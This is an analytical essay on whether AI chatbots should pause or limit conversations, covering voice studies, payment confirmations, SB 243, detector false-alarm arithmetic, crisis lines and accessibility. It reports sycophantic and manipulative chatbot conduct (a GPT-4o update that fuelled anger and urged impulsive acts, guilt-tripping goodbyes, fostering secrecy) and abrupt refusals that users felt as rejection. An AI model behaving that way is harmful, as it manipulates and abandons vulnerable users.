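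### Does talking make people more attached?

A human-sounding voice could make a chatbot harder to leave. The largest experiment on this is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by seven researchers at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned participants to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any topic.

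People spent longer with the voices than with text. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Listening to an answer can take longer than reading it, so the extra time doesn't necessarily mean that the voices were harder to stop using.

For the same amount of daily use, voice users ended the study less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, but the differences were very small. On a five-point scale of dependence, users of the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower than text users, and users of the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower.

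The qualification "for the same amount of daily use" matters because the voices, though randomly assigned, affected how long people talked. A text user who spent six minutes a day may have been unusually keen on the chatbot, while a voice user who spent the same time may have been fairly typical. The cooperation experiments had a similar problem, because discarding people who missed a deadline undid the random assignment. The total effect of giving people a voice chatbot could be less favourable, since voice users talked for longer and longer use went with more dependence.

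The apparent advantage of voice also faded among heavier users. With more daily use, people with the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic chatbot use than comparable text users. But the study didn't assign people to heavy use, so loneliness may have led them to talk more, rather than the other way round. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either mode was better than no chatbot.

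The experiment provides even less evidence about the conversations that pauses are meant to interrupt, such as those with an AI companion that last until three in the morning. Its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, and most participants used ChatGPT for about as long as the study required.

Text conversations were more emotional than spoken ones. Text users revealed more about themselves, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking where others can hear, and ChatGPT responded to them with more empathy. It ignored users' boundaries in about 14% of messages with the engaging voice, compared with 3% in text, according to automated ratings. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice system may have cut people off before they could put their thoughts into words, which would make its quick turn-taking part of the problem.

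GPT-Live is better at waiting, but OpenAI has not yet shown that it is better at avoiding attachment. The GPT-Live system card reports scores for replies to prompts about emotional reliance, with 1 as the best possible score. On difficult prompts from real conversations, the main GPT-Live model scored 0.82 and Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. On artificial prompts, the main model scored 0.91 and Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.72.

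The result on real prompts is a little more worrying than it looks, because OpenAI built that test around cases where the older system had responded imperfectly, which should have made it easier for a new model to improve. The self-harm score did improve, from 0.89 to 0.96. These scores also measure only the model's replies, and a user may become attached to a chatbot whose individual replies are all acceptable. OpenAI says it is monitoring emotional reliance after the launch, which could eventually provide better evidence.

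### When the assistant can spend money

Payments are easier to slow down than emotional conversations because a transfer can be delayed while the conversation continues, whereas a harmful sentence can't be held back once the user has heard it. GPT-Live passes complicated work to another model and can keep talking while that work continues. OpenAI notes that it can also keep talking while the developer's application reviews a result. A user could therefore ask for a £2,000 transfer and chat at normal speed while the payment waited until the next day.

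The obvious safeguard is for the assistant to read the action back, for instance by naming the amount and recipient of a payment, and ask whether to go ahead. This helps because voice transcripts contain mistakes. Suppose an assistant mishears the amount in 20 of 1,000 payments, and users catch 18 of these errors when they hear the amount again, leaving 2 wrong payments. But if another 20 users are buying something on impulse, reading it back may stop hardly any of them, because the assistant has understood them correctly.

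Confirmation therefore protects against misunderstanding more than against impulse. The higher success rate in İnan and colleagues' simulated bookings meant only that more users got the booking they wanted, so an impulsive buyer who got what they asked for would also count as a success. Protecting that buyer requires a waiting period, or at least a right to withdraw.

A spoken "yes" is also weak evidence that the user agreed to something expensive, because it may answer a different question or come from someone else in the room. Full-Duplex-Bench now includes recordings in which another person talks to the user or speech plays in the background, which suggests that developers consider such confusion a real problem. A telephone scammer can also tell the victim to say yes. For a large payment, a screen that shows the amount and has a separate approval button lets the user check the amount and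 leaves a clearer record.

OpenAI's guidance leaves the final safeguard to the developer's application rather than the voice model. *Building Voice Agents* describes an option that stops the assistant from using a tool until the user approves, and OpenAI suggests a human review before actions such as cancellations. But an application can also reuse one approval for the rest of a session. This is convenient for looking up train times but risky for payments, because a user who calmly approved the first payment may not be asked about later ones.

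Saying "stop" may not help either, because GPT-Live may fall silent when interrupted while the task continues in the background. A developer has to cancel the task separately and confirm that the cancellation worked. If the connection fails after a payment goes through, the application must check whether the payment was made before trying again, or it may pay twice. A short hold before the money leaves would make all of these errors easier to fix.

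### The exemption for voice devices

California's first companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), excludes some voice assistants. The exemption covers stand-alone devices that work as a speaker and voice-command interface and act as a voice-activated assistant. To qualify, a device must not sustain a relationship across several interactions or produce output likely to cause an emotional response.

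A kitchen speaker that sets timers and reports the weather clearly qualifies for the exemption. ChatGPT Voice on a phone does not, because it isn't a stand-alone device. A speaker that remembers a child's worries and asks about them the next day should lose the exemption.

The law is hard to apply to a smart speaker that has no memory between conversations but can talk for three hours in one night. It doesn't sustain a relationship in the ordinary sense, so its legal status may depend on whether its output is "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". A bedtime story or a reply to someone who is crying can elicit such responses, but the law does not explain how a company should judge the likelihood.

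If the device is exempt, SB 243 places no duties on its maker. A child could tell an exempt speaker about wanting to die, and the law would not require the speaker to mention a crisis line. The exemption makes sense for a device that can only follow simple commands, but people may confide in a speaker without knowing what it can do.

SB 243 requires the voice services it covers to give minors a "clear and conspicuous" break reminder, but it does not specify whether the reminder should be spoken or shown on screen. A teenager lying in the dark with earphones in may not read a message on a locked phone, and may talk over a spoken one.

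## When is a pause worth its cost?

A chatbot that pauses people will mostly pause people who were never in danger. Someone drafting a wedding speech at midnight may have to wait ten minutes because the same rule might stop someone else from doing something terrible. For each person the system pauses, the pause is worth imposing if

p × s × H > c

where p is the chance that the person would otherwise come to harm, s is the share of such harms that the pause prevents, H is the size of the harm, and c is the average cost to everyone paused, including any harm the pause itself causes.

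The chance of harm depends on whom the system pauses, and is tiny if it pauses everybody. Most research on friction is about s, which falls when people can open another chatbot instead of waiting. The harm, H, ranges from an embarrassing message to a death. A pause usually wastes a few minutes, but sometimes it makes a person feel rejected or causes a delay in an emergency.

Dividing both sides by s × H gives p > c/(s × H). A question that takes five seconds to answer can therefore be worthwhile even when danger is unlikely. Locking an account for an hour requires a higher chance of harm, a more serious harm or better evidence that the lock works. To use the rule, people who favour or oppose a pause must say roughly how many wasted waits they think are as bad as one death, because the rule doesn't provide that number.

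### Most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are at serious risk in a given week. A detector catches 80% of those, which is 1,200 people. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. About 11% of the people it flags are therefore at risk. If every flag triggers a pause, and the pause helps 5% of the people correctly flagged, it helps 60 people, with about 166 needless pauses for each of them.

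The 0.15% comes from OpenAI, and the other figures are assumptions. The table changes them one at a time, keeping the 5%.

| Scenario | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right | Needless pauses per person helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1,200 | 9,985 | 11% | 166 |
| Detector catches 95% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% | 140 |
| Detector wrongly flags only 0.1% | 1,200 | 999 | 55% | 17 |
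| Only 0.07% of users are at risk | 560 | 9,993 | 5% | 357 |
| No detector, everyone gets a pause | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% | 13,313 |

Reducing false alarms improves the balance between a pause's benefits and burdens far more than catching the last few people at risk, though those who are missed may disagree.

In the first row, the pause helps one person for every 186 pauses, counting those for people in danger whom it doesn't help. At ten minutes each, that is 31 hours of waiting. Most people would accept that wait to prevent a death, but hardly anyone would to prevent a rude email. Seriously harming 5% of the people rightly flagged, or just 0.6% of those wrongly flagged, would cancel the benefit, because the pause would then harm as many people as it helps. A side effect that affects only 0.6% of people would be hard to detect in a trial.

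OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) seems to give the company's latest published rates. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the rate in the fourth row. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that these rates meant about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. The detector in the example would wrongly flag about 8 million people a week on a service that size.

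These rates are rough. If OpenAI's method wrongly counted even 0.1% of users as suicidal, errors would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A person who shows such signs may not come to harm that week, so the real p is lower than the share of correct flags.

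The share of correct flags also depends on whether the detector checks a week of use or a single message. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages. If the detector in the example checked individual messages with the same error rates, fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

The assumed 80% may be too high. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a review of research mostly on older models, reports that systems flagged only 56.6% of self-harm prompts, even when these were explicit. OpenAI has written that when its systems fail to block content they should, the classifier has usually underestimated how serious the content was. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases but also produce more false alarms.

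At this scale, the detector would produce too many flags for people to check before anyone gets a pause. With 800 million users, it would produce about 9 million flags a week, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than 18,000 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

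A quicker second check is to ask the user. Just as doctors confirm a screening result before they operate, a chatbot could respond to a flag by asking directly whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves. It could then reserve stronger measures, such as locking the account, for people who say yes or give other worrying answers. Some people will lie, but the question takes only a few seconds to answer.

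### What should set off the pause?

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it misses | Whom it pauses needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Long spirals and lost sleep | A dangerous exchange that takes five minutes | People working, and people who type slowly |
| Detected emotion | Open distress | Calm planning, and distress phrased as a factual question | People venting, and novelists |
| Rising hostility | Anger building towards a threat | Despair, and spirals of flattery or affection | People swearing at the chatbot |
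| An irreversible action | Payments, deletions and messages that go through the assistant | Anything the user does without the assistant | People who made up their minds days ago |

Time is the easiest trigger to apply, and it doesn't require the company to analyse what anyone writes. But the legal limits and reminders start at one to three hours, and many of Deisenhammer's patients recalled acting within ten minutes.

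Emotion seems more closely tied to danger, but much of it is harmless. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. About 44% had used it to vent, and only four people described active suicidal thoughts. Some distress was also hard to detect. One person who was asking about themselves asked how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder.

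Users may also learn what sets off the detector. *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024), an interview study of 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health, describes a man who began avoiding certain subjects after the system flagged his message. If half the people at risk did the same, a detector that had caught 80% of them would catch 40%, and the company might take the drop in flags to mean that fewer people were at risk.

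A hostility detector also raises false alarms, as ConvoWizard's users found, and it misses friendly escalation, like the flattery in Moore and colleagues' logs. Sometimes the chatbot causes the hostility. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. A detector that monitored only the users would have flagged their change in mood and missed the fault in the product. OpenAI withdrew the update, which was a better remedy than pausing angry users' conversations.

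An irreversible action is the most precise trigger for a pause, because the system only has to detect that it is about to send money or delete a folder, rather than infer anyone's state of mind. But this trigger misses a lot of harm. A user can copy an angry message and send it from their own phone, and self-harm doesn't pass through the assistant at all.

Requiring two detectors to flag someone before a pause would prevent most false alarms if their errors were unrelated. If each detector caught 80% of the 1,500 people at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, both would flag 960 people at risk and only about 100 others. However, they would miss 540 people at risk, compared with 300 for one detector alone. The same frantic sentence may also cause both detectors to err, which would make the improvement smaller.

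### Someone in crisis

Suicidal people are at the greatest risk from a dangerous reply, and possibly also from being left alone. Some of the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed experienced safety warnings and referrals as rejection. Li, 18, said it felt "like you lost your last chance to talk to people". Anna, 24, told her chatbot that she had already called a crisis line and it hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional.

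Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They argue that a sudden ending can leave people ashamed or less willing to seek help again, and note that therapists regard ending treatment without a transition as abandonment. The paper is conceptual, and its examples include an anonymous social media post, so it can't establish how common the harm is. As the earlier example showed, though, the harm could outweigh the benefit even if it were uncommon.

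People often turn to a chatbot because nobody else is available, and a pause makes the chatbot unavailable too. Constant availability was among the top reasons for using chatbots in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, and about a third of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had no friend or professional they could reach at the time.

Afterwards, 60% of those respondents took what the researchers considered a positive step: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. This is encouraging but weak evidence for letting people continue the conversation. The study recruited respondents through a mental health charity's website and newsletter and asked about their most memorable experience, which all of them had survived. It had no comparison group, and four people with active suicidal thoughts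 are far too few to show what helps someone in that state.

None of the 53 reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot repeatedly suggested it. One got frustrated with the suggestions and went to sleep. So a pause that consists of a locked screen and a phone number may have an s close to zero for people like these. They may open another chatbot instead, and it may be worse. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a test in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots gave an adequate crisis response.

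Continuing the conversation can also be dangerous. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). We can't know whether she would have told one of them if the chatbot had stopped replying. But a conversation that brings someone enough relief to get through the night can also make it easier for them to keep hiding their suicidal thoughts from other people.

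Chatbots differ widely in how long they keep recommending outside help to a suicidal user who refuses it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused up to ten suggestions of outside help. Every chatbot recommended help at first. After that, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

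The chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could encourage secrecy like that in Rottenberg's case. But persistence alone wasn't clearly better. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Across all the chatbots, 8,818 replies urged the user to get help, but only 2% of those asked what was stopping them, a question that would have suited Anna.

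The results don't show which approach saves lives, because no real person was at risk and Nepal and colleagues used the models without the instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add. The researchers, three of whom work in psychiatry, think it is hard to justify a chatbot dropping the subject after one refusal, but they aren't sure how persistent it should be.

Clinicians disagree about much of this. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge whether its models' replies were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 16 experts, including a clinician who wanted chatbots to offer tailored resources instead of acting as therapists. Another clinician stressed that someone who comes to therapy is, on some level, looking for help, which is a reason not to turn them away. An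 advocate for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder warned that a long chat can feed a compulsion to seek reassurance. For that group, a limit might be part of the treatment.

### What crisis lines do

Crisis lines have faced the same choice for decades, and they generally try to keep suicidal callers talking. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found less suicidal distress after the call in all nine telephone studies it covered. Some of that distress might have eased anyway, since people tend to call when they feel worst. Trained counsellors also usually answered the calls, so the finding is weak evidence about chatbots. Still, it suggests that conversation during a crisis can be safe when the other party knows what to do.

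How a conversation ends also matters. *Young People's Satisfaction With and Perceived Impact of a Multichannel Mental Health Helpline* reports that young people who thought volunteers were hurrying to end the chat felt unheard, and that some who mainly received links felt pushed away.

The best parallel to a usage limit is how helplines treat people who call frequently. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) analysed 18 months of calls to Lifeline, an Australian crisis line. It found that 3% of callers made 60% of the calls, an average of about 95 each. Many had serious mental and physical health problems, and in a separate survey 39% of frequent callers said they were in an immediate crisis. Some called out of habit, and unlimited access seemed to reinforce the habit.

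A few earlier studies found that limiting the number and length of calls, or giving the caller one regular supporter, could reduce calls and, to a lesser extent, suicidality. Most of that research was old and weak. Pirkis and colleagues proposed that callers who chose to take part would have a regular, specially trained supporter and agreed calling times. They would then end each call knowing when the next one would be and who would answer.

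Helplines also limit calls because one person's tenth call of the day can keep someone else from getting through. Chatbots don't have that problem, so their developers have less reason to limit conversations for everybody.

A chatbot can compromise by handing a user over to a person, but some people drop out before they get help. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* reports that in 2025 an average of 11.3% of contacts to Nevada's crisis line disconnected before anyone answered. In an American study described in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, 41.9% of callers followed through on a referral to health care. If both figures applied to a chatbot's users, and all of them called, about 37% would reach the care the line referred them to. Alerts to parents can also fail, as Chakarian (2026) reported in October in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards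 failed to alert parents*.

On this evidence, it is probably better to keep the conversation open and change how the chatbot responds. Ni and Yang suggest that the chatbot acknowledge the person's distress, explain its limits in plain words, and offer options such as a calming exercise, help writing to someone they trust, or planning a call to a helpline. Nobody seems to have tested this sequence. OpenAI has moved some sensitive conversations to safer models, which changes the replies without making anyone wait.

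That advice assumes that the replies are decent. If a chatbot is encouraging someone to die, every further minute is dangerous, and ending the conversation is right even if it feels like rejection. Carrier alleges failures of this kind. Automatic endings are therefore most justified for the worst chatbots. But the makers of those chatbots are probably the least likely to build an automatic ending that works.

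### People who can't afford to wait

One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents, whose heart rate had reached 200, asked ChatGPT what was happening and when to go to hospital. An emotion detector might well have flagged that message. If one in 10,000 wrongly flagged people has an emergency, the detector in the example will delay help in about one emergency a week for every million users. Any pause should therefore leave emergency information available and let users skip it by saying that the matter is urgent. Some people will abuse that option, which lowers s, but making someone wait for advice about a choking child is much worse.

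Time limits also restrict disabled people more than other users. Someone who types eight words a minute with an eye tracker can write only a fifth as much in an hour as someone who types forty. When an assistant locks, people who use it to speak, read or control the lights lose those functions as well as the conversation. If a screen reader can't announce the countdown, its user may think the app is broken.

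The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for websites, require at their strictest level that users be able to postpone or suppress interruptions, except in an emergency. An enforced pause conflicts with this requirement because users can't postpone or suppress it. A company could count turns instead of minutes, exempt assistive functions, and let people extend a limit without proving a disability. Each accommodation makes the pause easier to avoid, but without them the heaviest burden would usually fall on people the pause was never meant for.

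### Whose decision is it?

Even if a pause does more good than harm, an adult may object that how long they talk to a chatbot is their own business. Pauses triggered by detecting emotion are more intrusive, because the company has to analyse private messages for signs of weakness to decide when to overrule the person who wrote them.

One reply is that people can choose the limits themselves. Someone who set a midnight cut-off that afternoon has agreed to the pause, even if they resent it at five past twelve. But this doesn't settle whether to follow their earlier choice or their later one, since they may have learned in the meantime that a friend is in hospital and need to talk. Nor does it justify pausing people who never chose a limit.

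John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* offers a narrow defence of pauses for adults. Mill thought it acceptable to seize someone about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because they presumably didn't want to fall. Once they knew of the danger, the choice was generally theirs, though Mill made exceptions for children and for people too agitated or absorbed to think clearly. This reasoning supports a brief interruption to check that someone understands what they are doing, but it gives much less support to a two-hour daily limit for adults who understand and want to continue.

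### Friction that serves the company

Behavioural economists call friction "sludge" when it makes it harder for people to do what is good for them, such as having to phone a company to cancel a subscription that took one click to start. A day's wait before an assistant signs a user up for an expensive service protects the user, but the same wait before it cancels the service is sludge that benefits the company.

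A useful test of a pause is how users get out of it. If they can pay to skip it, the company is selling relief from the pause. Chatbots that respond to a goodbye with guilt add sludge by making it harder to leave. Cutting off a suicidal user might also serve the company, since its chat logs won't show what happens next. Ni and Yang note that safety measures are partly meant to reduce liability, which is not the same as reducing harm.

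Companies are usually tempted to do the opposite and avoid pauses that work. Suppose a company loses as much from a pause, through reduced use, as its users do, but bears only 1% of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. It will then pause people only when the risk is 100 times the level at which the pause becomes worthwhile for everyone. A company that acts alone may also lose customers to rivals that don't make them wait.

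A company's incentive to slow users down can depend on how it charges, who owns it and what it is liable for. Each message from a flat-fee subscriber adds to the company's costs, so it might benefit from slowing its heaviest users, as long as they don't cancel. State-owned Norsk Tipping adopted 15-minute breaks that a private casino might have resisted. If chatbot companies were liable for harm to users, much as British banks must reimburse scam victims, they would have a reason to use pauses that work. But that liability could also push them to cut off anyone who sounds distressed, unless they were equally liable for the harm caused by cutting people off.
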